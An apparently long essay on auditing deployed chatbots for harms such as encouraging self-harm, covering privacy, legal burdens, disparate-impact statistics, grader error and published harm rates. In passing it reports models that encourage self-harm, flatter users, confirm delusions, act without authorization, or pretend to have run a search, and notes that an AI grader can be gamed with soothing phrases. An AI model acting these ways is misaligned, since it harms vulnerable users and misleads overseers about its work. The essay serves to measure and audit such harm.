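None of the assessments described here is designed to measure how often a chatbot harms ordinary users. The transcripts that Transluce will read come from training and testing, so OpenAI does not have to decide whether outsiders may read its customers' messages.

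### Protecting the users

Conversations about self-harm are among the most private records a company can hold, but an auditor of that harm needs them. Removing names does not make the conversations anonymous, because people describe their jobs, families and illnesses in ways a neighbor would recognize. Brundage and colleagues point out that privacy law also restricts access to some data.

A developer can avoid handing over most conversations by running the auditor's detector on its own servers and returning only the counts. The auditor then reads a small random sample on site, under a confidentiality agreement, to see how often the detector is wrong. To check that the developer searched all of its logs, the auditor could hold fifty harmful test conversations beforehand through ordinary accounts, without telling the developer which ones. It would then see whether the count includes those conversations.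 Very small counts also need care, because a count of one user in a particular town may identify that person.

Software can add protection by letting an auditor analyze the data without seeing it in raw form. Brundage and colleagues mention a trial of this by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but it covered only small systems that were not in production. An auditor could also ask users to donate their conversations. Donors are self-selected, and people are unlikely to offer conversations they are ashamed of, so donated logs are better for understanding how a harm develops than for estimating its rate.

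A developer can reasonably cite privacy when refusing to hand over a copy of its logs, but these methods make privacy a weak reason to withhold every statistic drawn from them.

### What to infer from a refusal

In EU discrimination law, a claimant first establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the defendant must then prove that there was none. The Danish company Danfoss paid individual supplements that its workers could not trace to any clear criteria. In 1989 the European Court of Justice held that an employer with such an opaque pay system must prove that it does not discriminate once a woman shows that, across a relatively large number of employees, women earn less on average than men.

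In 2012 the same court considered the case of Galina Meister, a software developer of Russian origin. A German company twice rejected her without an interview and would not tell her whether it had hired someone else. The court held that she had no right to this information, but that a refusal to give any access to it could be one factor supporting a presumption of discrimination. The national court also had to consider other circumstances, such as whether her qualifications matched the advertised job. The German federal labor court later dismissed her claim.

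In both cases the claimant needed something besides the employer's silence. The same requirement seems right for audits, because developers have honest reasons to withhold information. Anthropic's worry about helping rival developers is plausible even to someone who dislikes how much it redacted. While audits are voluntary, a harsh rule could also lead developers to invite no auditor. Yet if refusing has no consequences, only developers with good results will share them.

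Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and they cite two financial auditing standards as precedents. Those standards are milder than the recommendation. An accountant who can't get enough evidence to judge the accounts qualifies the opinion or declines to give one, and gives an adverse opinion only with enough evidence that the accounts are materially wrong.

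An audit could use both responses. Suppose outside tests show that a chatbot's harm rate rose from 2 to 4 per 1,000 after an update, and the developer refuses to release even a count from its logs. The auditor may reasonably infer that the count would not have contradicted the tests, and treat the prima facie case as made. The developer can still answer that case by producing the count. If the outside tests had shown no increase, the auditor could conclude from the same refusal only that it could not reach a finding. Either way, the auditor should offer the developer a less intrusive way to supply the evidence before inferring anything, and should publish the request and the reason for refusing it.

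### The penalty for measuring

A company lawyer might object that measuring harm creates evidence against the company. If a developer tracks how often its model encourages self-harm, a plaintiff may obtain the figures and argue that the company knew about the harm. A competitor that never measured it would have no such figures to hand over. Inviting an auditor adds to the risk, because a court may be able to obtain the auditor's files too. OpenAI's published contract terms allow disclosure under a court order, provided the researcher tries to keep the material confidential.

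One reply is to make internal measurements privileged, so that opponents can't use them in court. Existing privileges offer limited protection. Attorney-client privilege covers what a company tells its lawyer, but not the underlying facts. US courts have also been reluctant to recognize a general privilege for self-criticism. In 1990 the University of Pennsylvania argued that handing tenure reviews to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission would make reviewers less candid, but the Supreme Court unanimously refused to recognize a privilege for the reviews. A broad privilege would let a company find out about a serious harm, do nothing and keep the evidence from the people who were hurt.

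Congress adopted a narrower solution for lenders in 1996. A lender that voluntarily tests itself for discrimination can keep the results out of a lawsuit, but only if it takes appropriate corrective action when the test suggests a violation. The rules cover tests that create new information, such as sending people to pose as borrowers, and exclude analysis of existing loan files. An equivalent for AI could protect simulated conversations if the developer fixes what it finds and shows the auditor the results, while leaving production logs open to discovery.

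Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbors, or legal protections for people who meet set conditions, for good-faith safety research and auditing. Auditors would have to follow established practice, and nobody could escape liability they ought to bear. These protections would make auditing less risky for auditors, but a developer that fears what its own data might show needs something closer to the lenders' bargain.

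Requiring measurement addresses the incentive more directly, because ignorance is no longer an advantage. Kim and Eisler's outcome reports would require measurement of discrimination. The 1978 federal guidelines on employee selection went further by allowing enforcement agencies to infer that a selection process had an adverse impact if the employer failed to keep the required records and a group was underrepresented in the job.

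A purely voluntary audit can copy a little of this through its burdens of proof. A developer that never measured the effects of the challenged practice will struggle to justify it at step two. At step three, the challenger rarely has the means to build and test another design, so records of the options the developer tried and rejected may be the most valuable evidence the developer holds. An auditor should ask on the first day for those records to be preserved, before anyone knows which side they will help.

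## Testing whether a difference is real and large enough

When an auditor counts harmful conversations for two versions of a model, the harm rates will almost never be equal, even if the challenged feature has no effect. This is because the auditor sees only a sample of conversations and the model's outputs are partly random. Before asking the developer for a justification, the auditor has to decide whether chance could explain the gap and whether the gap is big enough to matter. Courts have faced both questions since the 1970s, and the best-known tool from that period, the four-fifths rule, is a poor guide to either.

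### The four-fifths rule

Four federal agencies published the rule in their 1978 guidelines on employee selection. Proving that a hiring test predicts job performance is expensive, and the agencies asked for that proof only if the test had an adverse impact, so they needed a quick way to spot one. The rule divides one group's selection rate by the rate of the group that does best:

selection ratio = p₁ / p₂

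Here p₁ is the share of the disadvantaged group that the employer selects, and p₂ is the share it selects from the group with the highest selection rate. The agencies generally treat a ratio p₁/p₂ below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. If an employer hires 14% of Black applicants and 20% of white applicants, the ratio is 0.7, which is below that threshold.

The agencies called this a rule of thumb for setting their own priorities. They could count a smaller gap if it was both statistically and practically significant, and could disregard a larger one if it rested on small numbers. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, conclude from the case law that courts may find a disparate impact when the ratio is above 0.8 and may find none when it is below. The rule may soon lose its official standing. Law360's *EEOC Poised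 To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old hiring guidelines, apparently the 1978 ones.

Many computer scientists nevertheless treat the ratio as the legal test. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace how researchers on algorithmic fairness turned the rule into a "disparate impact" metric, which popular fairness software then adopted. Under this metric, a dataset has disparate impact if the ratio is 0.8 or less. The metric leaves out most of what a court would examine, including which population is the right comparison and whether the employer can justify the practice. It also compares a minority with the majority, whereas the guidelines compare each group with the group that does best. A federal judge in Boston relied on the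 rule in 2012, as described below, so Watkins and colleagues overstate slightly when they write that only regulators use it, and only out of court.

Raghavan and Kim worry more about developers using the rule as a target. A company that sells hiring software may test its model, remove the data that contributes most to the gap, rebuild the model and repeat until it passes. But a model that picks applicants at random would pass too, so passing is no evidence that a model picks good applicants. A developer who works this way may also never find out why the gap arose.

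### Counting standard deviations

The selection ratio also doesn't account for sample size. Raghavan and Kim imagine two firms that each hire 30% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants, one with 100 applicants of each sex and the other with ten. If the small firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the rule would have flagged it for disadvantaging men.

Courts therefore usually prefer a significance test, which starts from the assumption that both groups have the same chance of selection and asks how often luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. That probability is the p-value. For two groups, a common version is the two-proportion z-test:

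z = (p₂ − p₁) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

The group sizes are n₁ and n₂, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. The denominator estimates how much the gap would typically vary by chance. Courts call this a standard deviation (statisticians say standard error), so z is the size of the gap in standard deviations. A z of 1.96 corresponds to a p-value of 5%.

Suppose an employer selects 10 of 20 women and 14 of 20 men. The selection ratio is 0.50/0.70, or 0.71, so the rule flags it. The combined selection rate is 24/40, or 0.6, which makes the standard deviation of the difference in rates 0.155 and z about 1.3. An employer that treated the sexes identically would see a gap at least this large, in either direction, about one time in five.

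If a much bigger employer passes 9,700 of 10,000 women and 9,850 of 10,000 men, the ratio is 0.985, well above 0.8. But the standard deviation falls to 0.0021, so z is about 7, and luck is no longer a believable explanation. The four-fifths rule gets both cases wrong if the purpose is to find disparities that are probably real.

In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case about jury selection, the U.S. Supreme Court said that a difference of more than "two or three standard deviations" would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random. The Court applied the same rough threshold to the hiring of teachers in *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977). A later judge observed that every number greater than two or three is greater than two, so the phrase doesn't set an exact threshold. Most federal courts have settled on 1.96 standard deviations.

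### Why the ratio fails for rare harms

Starting in 1999, the Boston Police Department tested its officers' hair for cocaine every year. Over eight years, 1.3% of tests on Black officers and cadets came back positive (55 of 4,222), compared with just under 0.3% of tests on white officers and cadets (30 of 10,835). Ten Black plaintiffs, most of whom had lost their jobs, denied using cocaine and argued that the test produced false positives in hair like theirs.

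The trial judge, George O'Toole, compared pass rates. Califano and Kappelman (2012) report that the Black pass rate was at least 97% of the white one, and that he found the question "not even close" under the four-fifths rule. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed him. In *Jones v. City of Boston*, Judge Kayatta (2014) pointed out that the gap over the eight years was 7.14 standard deviations, so it was almost certainly not due to chance alone.

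When nearly every outcome is good, the ratio between two groups' rates of good outcomes stays close to 1. If two versions of a chatbot encourage self-harm in 0.3% and 0.1% of relevant conversations, their safe rates are 99.7% and 99.9%. The ratio is 0.998, even though one version encourages self-harm three times as often. Even if the better version never encouraged self-harm, the four-fifths rule would not flag the worse one until it did so in more than 20% of relevant conversations.

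| Comparison | Ratio of good outcomes | Ratio of bad outcomes | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 selected against 14 of 20 | 0.71 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 9,700 of 10,000 passed against 9,850 | 0.985 | 2.0 | 7.2 |
| Boston hair tests, 1999 to 2006 | 0.990 | 4.7 | 7.1 |
| Chatbot harm rates of 0.3% and 0.1%, 10,000 conversations each | 0.998 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

Comparing harm rates instead of safe rates can make the rule too sensitive. Watkins and colleagues note that swapping the good outcome for the bad one gives a different ratio, and Kayatta shows how much can depend on the choice. If a police force fires 90 of its 500 Black officers and none of its 1,200 white ones, the retention rates are 82% and 100%, so the force passes. It fails if the rule compares firing rates, but it would also have failed for firing a single Black officer. Similarly, a model would fail for one bad reply if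 its comparator produced none.

The choice of significance test also matters when there are very few bad outcomes. In 2006, 5 of 522 Black employees and 2 of 1,289 white employees tested positive in Boston. The z formula above gives about 2.5 standard deviations for those counts, but the department's figure was 1.95, just short of the usual threshold. The formula uses an approximation that works badly with only seven cases. Fisher's exact test avoids it by directly calculating the probability of each possible split of the seven cases. An auditor of rare harms should therefore name the test in the audit plan.

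### How small a difference should count

Given enough data, a significance test will detect a difference too small to matter. Kayatta's example is a coin that lands on tails in 50.1% of a million flips. The result is statistically significant, but it amounts to one extra tail per thousand flips.

Boston argued that plaintiffs should therefore have to prove practical significance, meaning a gap large enough to be important. Kayatta took the argument seriously because the 1978 guidelines support it, a tiny gap is unlikely to be a sign of hidden intentional discrimination, and an employer that tries to remove one may not succeed. But he knew of no generally accepted way to measure practical significance, and he doubted that any single number could do it, because the seriousness of the harm matters as well as the size of the gap. For example, a small increase in mild side effects might not make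 a drug unsafe, while the same increase in deaths could be a reason to withdraw it.

The court held that plaintiffs do not have to prove practical significance to make a prima facie case. It expected the rest of the test to filter out most trivial claims, because small effects are hard to prove without a lot of data and the employer can still justify the practice. A challenger who then proposes an alternative has to show, with equal confidence, that it would have a smaller effect, which is difficult if the original effect was small. The court also saw little reason to keep a practice that serves no real need merely because it harms few people.

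Other courts disagree. The federal appeals court in New York rejected a claim in 1991 because the disparity, though statistically significant, was of limited magnitude, and Maatman and Riley (2014) contrast the Boston ruling with the approach of the Tenth Circuit, based in Denver. *The First Circuit Strikes Out in Jones v. City of Boston* (Stenger, 2015) argues for requiring practical significance. The Boston plaintiffs reached the third step. According to Jackson Lewis' *Case Alleging That Hair Follicle Drug Testing Has Disparate Impact on African-Americans*, the First Circuit later held that a jury could find hair tests just as accurate when random urine tests followed each positive result.

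An audit can do better than either side of this dispute because auditors write their own criteria. Suppose a developer compares 10 million conversations from each of two versions, and the number with a certain bad behavior rises from 30,000 to 30,600. The z-score is about 2.4, so the increase is probably real. If the behavior is excessive praise for a user's poem, the increase hardly seems worth making the developer defend the update, but 600 more conversations that encourage self-harm would be a serious matter. The criteria could set a minimum increase for each behavior, in extra cases per million conversations, with much lower minimums for the gravest harms.

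The auditor should then report a range as well as a verdict. For 30 harmful replies against 10, in 10,000 conversations each, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 8 to 32 extra harmful replies per 10,000. (Intervals calculated this way contain the true difference about 95% of the time.) If the minimum difference in the criteria is 5 per 10,000, the whole range is above it. If the minimum is 20, the range extends both below and above it, so the auditor can't tell whether the difference is large enough, even though it is statistically significant.

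### Choosing, combining and dividing the data

These calculations depend on which people or conversations the auditor counts. In *Hazelwood*, a school district outside St. Louis had hired 405 teachers over two years, and 15 of them (3.7%) were Black. The government compared this with the city and the surrounding county together, where 15.4% of teachers were Black. The district wanted to leave out the city, which tried to maintain a 50% Black teaching staff and might have drawn Black teachers away from the suburbs. In the county alone, 5.7% of teachers were Black.

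To compare a count x with a known share q of n people, the formula is:

z = (nq − x) / √[ nq(1 − q) ]

With the government's figure, the district would have been expected to hire about 62 Black teachers, and the shortfall was more than six standard deviations. With the district's figure, the expected number was 23, and the shortfall was less than two standard deviations. The Supreme Court sent the case back for the trial court to choose the right labor market. It also objected that the appeals court had relied on the makeup of the whole teaching staff and ignored the district's hiring since 1972, when Title VII began to apply to it. By the same logic, an auditor who challenges an update should not count conversations from before its release.

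Justice Stevens, in dissent, cited a law clerk's calculation that, even with the district's figure, random hiring would produce so large a disparity only about 5% of the time. The calculation seems to count only shortfalls. Counting equally large surpluses too would roughly double the probability, putting it clearly above the usual 5% limit. An auditor who suspects that an update made a model worse could reasonably count only increases in harm, but has to commit to that before seeing the results.

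Developers can influence the pool. Raghavan and Kim warn that a company worried about its hiring model could add well-qualified applicants from the disadvantaged group to the test data, or use a small dataset so that nothing reaches significance. A chatbot developer could similarly pad a test set with harmless questions about recipes. When two versions each face the same number of conversations and harm is rare, the z formula simplifies to approximately:

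z ≈ (a − b) / √(a + b)

where a and b are the numbers of harmful replies. The total number of conversations has dropped out. Padding both test sets equally therefore makes the harm rates look tiny but leaves z almost unchanged. Shrinking the test set is more effective. With 30 harmful replies against 10, z is about 3.2, but with 3 against 1 it is only 1.

If two versions of a chatbot have different shares of low-risk conversations, comparing their overall rates can make the new version look more or less harmful than it is. Suppose both versions give harmful replies in 20 of every 1,000 conversations with people in crisis and in 1 of every 1,000 other conversations. If people in crisis account for 10% of the old version's conversations and 30% of the new one's, the overall rate rises from 2.9 to 6.7 per 1,000, although neither kind of user faces any more risk than before. Comparing the versions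 separately for each type of conversation avoids this error.

Some patterns also appear only when data are combined. In Boston, the gap was significant in only three of the eight years when each was tested separately, and some plaintiffs had tested positive in the other years. The department objected to combining the years because the same people took the test year after year, so the results were not independent. The court declined to consider this objection because the department had barely developed it, but lack of independence is a real concern for chatbots. Thirty harmful replies to one user are not thirty independent observations, so in such cases the auditor should count users instead of replies.

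The Boston plaintiffs treated eight years of testing as a single practice to show the disparity, but then argued that the department had to justify more than a dozen versions of the test separately. The court did not let them do both. An auditor who pools several model versions to show harm should likewise let the developer defend them together.

Dividing the data creates the opposite risk, a false alarm. If an auditor tests 20 groups of users at the 5% level and the update affected none of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, assuming the tests are independent. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, list multiple testing among the unsolved problems of AI auditing. Auditors usually test many criteria and repeat their tests over time, and they may not know in advance how many tests they will run.

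A standard correction divides the permitted false-positive rate by the number of tests. For 20 groups, a 5% threshold becomes 0.25%, or a z of about 3, and the audit would often miss real but moderate harms. Ignoring subgroups would be worse, since an average over all users can hide a serious harm to teenagers. A sensible compromise is to name a few vulnerable groups in the audit plan and test those strictly. The auditor can still search everywhere else, but should treat any apparent harm found there as a suspicion to check on new conversations.

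### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

Cen and Alur propose a way to connect these statistics with legal burdens. A significance test has a null hypothesis, the claim that stands unless the evidence is strong enough to reject it. They suggest treating it as a legal presumption. Let g measure how far a system exceeds what the audit's criteria allow, so that the system complies if g is zero or less. An auditor who presumes compliance tests:

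H₀: g ≤ 0 against H₁: g > 0

If the auditor swaps the two hypotheses, the system counts as non-compliant until the evidence shows otherwise. To compare two versions of a chatbot, the auditor could define g as the new version's harm rate minus the old version's, minus any increase the criteria permit.

The choice of null hypothesis determines who benefits from weak data. Cen and Alur give the example of New York City's Local Law 144, which requires employers to commission a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. The city's rules call for enough historical data to make the audit "statistically significant", but do not specify the null hypothesis or the period the data must cover. If the auditor presumes compliance, an employer has an incentive to hand over as little data as possible. And if the tool is in fact fair, more data will not produce the significant result that the rules seem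 to demand, because a test can reject the presumption of fairness but cannot confirm it.

When harms are rare, a presumption of compliance gives the developer of the worse version a strong incentive to run a small test. If the true harm rates are 0.3% and 0.1%, a test with 1,000 conversations per version has only about a one-in-seven chance of finding a significant difference. With 10,000 per version, the chance is nearly nine in ten. If the developer instead had to prove a harm rate below 1 in 1,000, it would prefer a larger test. A test of 200 conversations without harm would not be enough, because a model exactly at that limit would produce that result 82% of the time.

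The proposal makes these incentives easy to see, but a null hypothesis is much harder to overcome than an ordinary burden of persuasion. In a civil case, the side with the burden wins if its claim is more likely true than not. A test at the 5% level requires much stronger evidence. If an employer selects 10 of 20 women and 14 of 20 men, a judge with no other evidence might well think the process probably favored men, but the test would not reject the presumption. The p-value measures how surprising the data would be if the presumption were true, not how likely the presumption is to be true.

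The permitted rate of false alarms, which Cen and Alur call the tolerance, is a policy decision as much as a statistical one. They have the auditor choose it, which is risky if the auditor is also the challenger or if the developer is paying the auditor. The 5% convention does not settle what the tolerance should be. In Boston, the court accepted 5% because the department did not dispute it, and Raghavan and Kim note that courts have also used 10% and 1%. Whoever writes the audit's criteria should set the tolerance, and in a voluntary audit both sides should agree to it before anyone sees the data.

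A false alarm at step one requires the developer to explain itself, whereas a missed harm ends the inquiry. Explaining is a burden, and Raghavan and Kim stress how expensive a prima facie case is for an employer. Still, for encouragement of self-harm, a 10% significance level seems easier to defend than a 1% level.

The criteria also need to limit how often the test misses real harms, which a significance test alone does not do. They might require at least an 80% chance of detecting a tripled harm rate. If there is too little data to meet that requirement and no difference appears, the auditor should report the test as inconclusive, not as a pass. The system can still be presumed compliant, as it would be in court.

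## Measuring harmful behavior in a deployed model

To compare two versions of a deployed chatbot, an auditor has to count the harmful replies from each. These are scattered among millions of ordinary replies, and nobody can read them all. The auditor has to sample conversations, have people or software label them, and allow for wrong labels. Errors at any of these steps can be larger than the difference between the two versions.

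### Defining, counting and sampling

With a good definition of a harmful behavior, two people who read the same transcript will agree on whether the behavior occurred. "Encourages self-harm" is too vague to ensure this. An auditor might count any reply that approves of self-harm as a way of coping or discourages the user from getting help, and exclude discussion of research or of a character in the user's novel. A reply whose only fault is not mentioning a helpline belongs in a separate, milder category. Otherwise, the overall rate could fall sharply because minor failures became rarer, even if serious ones stayed just as common.

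The definition also has to describe what the model does, not how the user is feeling. The best-known figures, in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), mostly describe users. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users (roughly 1.2 million of about 800 million at the time) had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That figure would be the same however well ChatGPT had replied. For replies in real use, OpenAI reported only an estimated 65% drop in the share that fell short of its guidelines, which could mean a drop from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%.

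Rates also depend on the unit. OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of weekly users but in only 0.01% of messages. For an agent, the natural unit is usually the task. If an agent takes 300 actions per task and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deleting the wrong file, it will delete the wrong file in about 3% of tasks. The audit's criteria should name the unit in advance, because a developer could otherwise choose whichever unit gives the lowest rate.

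If each user contributes several conversations, the auditor needs a larger sample, because one person's conversations resemble each other. The required sample grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of conversations per user and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten conversations per user and a correlation of 0.1, the sample has to be 1.9 times as large. Anthropic avoided this problem in *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) by reducing a million conversations to about 639,000 from unique users. But someone who writes once then counts as much as someone who writes often, and the heaviest users may be the ones most at risk.

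To compare two harm rates p₁ and p₂, each version needs about this many conversations:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For harm rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, n is about 23,500 conversations per version.

An auditor can get more from the same effort by sampling risky conversations more heavily. Suppose 1% of conversations involve a person in crisis, and the model replies harmfully in 2% of those and in 0.01% of the rest. A random sample of 10,000 would contain about three harmful conversations. If the auditor takes 5,000 from each group instead, the crisis group alone should contain about 100. Weighting each group by its share of traffic gives the overall rate:

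0.01 × 2% + 0.99 × 0.01% ≈ 0.03%

However, a third of that rate comes from ordinary conversations, where a sample of 5,000 will probably contain no harm. The auditor also needs a method for identifying crisis conversations before sampling, and any that the method misses stay in the ordinary group.

### Why graders disagree

Psychiatrists and psychologists who rated ChatGPT's replies in serious mental health conversations agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, according to OpenAI. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. A common correction is:

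κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each clinician marked half the replies as undesirable, they would agree 50% of the time by chance. Observed agreement of 74% would then give a κ of 0.48, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

Clinicians may disagree about what is good for a patient, such as whether to go along with a frightened person's delusion for a moment to keep them talking. They may also draw the line between mild and severe in different places. Graders also disagree because they read different amounts of the conversation. For example, "You're right" can look harmless to a grader who hasn't seen what the user claimed forty messages earlier.

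AI graders introduce their own errors. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes a tool in which the company's model, Claude, answers set questions about each conversation. If a question asks Claude to name a problem and doesn't allow the answer "nothing notable", Claude will find a problem in every conversation. Its summaries also exaggerate and may describe simple agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy", partly because the tool's instructions favor clear descriptions of harm. Anthropic strongly advises against using these summaries to estimate how common a behavior is.

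*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one experiment the AI grader sometimes gave different labels to replies with no apparent difference. It also labeled replies with identical advice differently depending on whether they included words like "but you know best". A developer that knew this could lower its measured harm rate by adding such a phrase without changing the advice.

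Developers often use one of their own models to grade another, and the two may favor the same kinds of replies. An outside auditor should at least try a grader from a different company and compare both graders' labels with human labels. The auditor should also hide from the graders which version wrote each reply.

### Correcting for wrong labels

Even a good grader produces mostly false alarms when the harm is rare. Suppose 0.1% of conversations are harmful. The grader catches 90% of the harmful ones (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99% of the harmless ones (its specificity). In 100,000 conversations, it would give these results:

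| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flags are right, or about 8%. An auditor who reported the share of flagged conversations as the harm rate would publish 1.09%, about eleven times the truth. If the sensitivity and specificity are known, a standard formula removes the error:

harm rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

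The estimated rate of harmful behavior is (0.01089 − 0.01) / 0.89, or 0.1%. This estimate depends heavily on the specificity. If the auditor assumes a specificity of 99.1% instead of 99%, the estimate roughly doubles to 0.21%. At 98.9%, the estimate falls below zero.

False alarms also make differences between versions harder to detect. If another version harms users in 0.2% of conversations, double the first version's rate, the same grader flags 1.18% of its conversations. That is only 8% higher than the first version's flagged rate of 1.09%. To detect the difference from flags alone, the auditor would need about 222,000 conversations per version instead of 23,500.

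Having people read the flagged conversations and discard the false alarms solves most of this. With about 26,000 conversations per version, they would have to read about 590 transcripts in total.

Harmful conversations that the grader missed are harder to count. If people read 1,000 of the 98,911 unflagged conversations and find no harm, up to 0.3% of all the unflagged conversations could still be harmful. That is nearly 300 conversations, or three times the real total. It takes less work to plant conversations known to be harmful and count how many the grader flags. If it flags 45 of 50, its sensitivity, meaning the share of harmful conversations it flags, is probably between 79% and 96%. Dividing the 90 confirmed cases by the sensitivity gives a total between about 94 and 115. This works only if the planted conversations are as hard to spot as real ones.

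### Stating the interval

A sample with no harmful conversations still sets an upper limit on the harm rate. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent conversations are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is close to 3/n. The 95% upper bound is therefore about 3/n. *Propensity Inference* (2026) describes scripted tests of whether AI models act without authorization. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in none of 503 runs in one setting and none of 182 in another. The upper bounds are 0.6% and 1.6%, so neither result shows that the behavior is rarer than 1 in 1,000. To support a claim that the harm rate is below 1 in 10,000, an auditor would need about 30,000 conversations without harm.

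When the sample contains a few harms, the familiar "plus or minus" formula can fail. For 3 harmful conversations in 1,000, it gives a range from −0.04% to 0.64%, and a negative rate is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this. With p as the observed rate and z = 1.96, it is:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The Wilson interval for the same result runs from 0.10% to 0.88%. It accounts for chance variation in the sample but not for labeling errors, so a very large study can produce a narrow interval around a wrong rate. Auditors should recalculate the rate with the lowest and highest plausible sensitivity and specificity, and publish that wider range too.

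### Rates from real use

The published figures use such different definitions and units that nobody should rank companies by them.

| Measurement | What counts | Unit | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | Weekly user | 0.15% |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | Weekly user | 0.15% |
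| Sharma and colleagues, December 2025 data | Claude confirms a delusion or fabricates information | Conversation | 0.076% |
| Anthropic, March and April 2026 data | Claude flatters or agrees excessively | Conversation seeking personal guidance | 9% |

Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, studied 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. A small model removed irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for several ways a chatbot could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. The rate of severe potential to distort beliefs was 0.076%. At 100 million conversations a day, that would mean about 76,000 such conversations.

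The main weakness is how Sharma and colleagues checked the grader. More than 95% of its ratings were within one severity level of a human's, but with only four levels, a grader that called everything "mild" would meet that standard in every conversation except the severe ones. The check is therefore weak support for the rate that matters most. The first model also dropped about a tenth of the conversations it should have passed on. Sharma and colleagues caution against treating their figures as precise.

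Rates also vary widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software. In the later study of personal guidance, Anthropic found excessive agreement in 25% of relationship conversations and 38% of those about spirituality. Only about 6% of all conversations asked for guidance, so the overall rate of 9% in guidance conversations is equivalent to roughly 0.5% of Claude's traffic, which is equally accurate and which a developer would probably prefer to publish.

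Newer figures from OpenAI describe replies instead of users. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 to measure how often four successive models in the GPT-5 series broke OpenAI's rules in 20 ways. Replies that broke the self-harm rules fell from 5.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5 to 3.7 for GPT-5.4. Replies that fostered emotional reliance rose from about 13 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 to 32 for GPT-5.4.

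These rates come from an AI grader and are not corrected for its errors. If the grader wrongly flagged 1 harmless reply in 50,000, that would account for 2 of the 3.7 flagged replies per 100,000. Williams and colleagues also left out business customers, users who had not agreed to let OpenAI train on their data, conversations with attached files, and Temporary Chats, which people might well choose for embarrassing subjects.

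Independent researchers have started working with developers' data. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes projects by groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, each covering about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The researchers chose the questions but received only summaries and counts, so they could not check the labels against the conversations.

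### Scripted tests

In a scripted test, the auditor writes or selects the user's side of the conversation. The auditor can then test situations that are rare in real use every time, send both versions exactly the same messages, and avoid exposing anyone's private conversations. But the failure rate depends on how difficult the messages are. OpenAI chooses difficult ones and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

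The figures in Williams and colleagues show how much the two can differ. The hard prompts in this table are real messages that previously led a model to misbehave.

| Category | Bad replies per 100,000 in real use, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | Failures on hard prompts, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 5.0 to 3.7 | 4.7% to 1.3% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.2 to 11.4 | 7.7% to 0.0% |
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 to 15.9 | 2.1% to 2.9% |
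| Extremism | 0.8 to 4.6 | 0.0% to 0.0% |

For self-harm, GPT-5.4 failed about 350 times as often on the hard prompts as in real use. This gap matters because the two failure rates don't always move together. Across three model releases, a real-world rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases, and the rate on the hard prompts moved in the same direction in only 7 of them.

Williams and colleagues did better by replaying real conversations. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, had the new model write the next reply, and graded it. This predicted the direction of change in 12 of the same 13 cases, but its estimates of the rates were less reliable. For GPT-5.4, they were about as accurate overall as assuming that every rate would stay the same as under the previous model. The replay also predicted that emotional reliance would fall slightly, but it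 more than doubled. The largest error was for GPT-5.4 using a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, which happened 21 times as often as predicted.

An outside auditor can do something similar by replaying conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. With 100,000 conversations replayed per model, this method correctly predicted about 64% of the time which of two models would misbehave more. That is better than guessing, but too inaccurate to decide a close case.

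Replays of single messages may still miss harms that build up slowly. *DelusionEval* (2026) measures how current models continue 677 conversation histories from 18 people who reported spiraling into delusions while using chatbots. These histories are far longer and more realistic than most scripted conversations. Because these people came forward after something had gone wrong, auditors can use the results to compare models on dangerous conversations, but not to estimate how common such conversations are.

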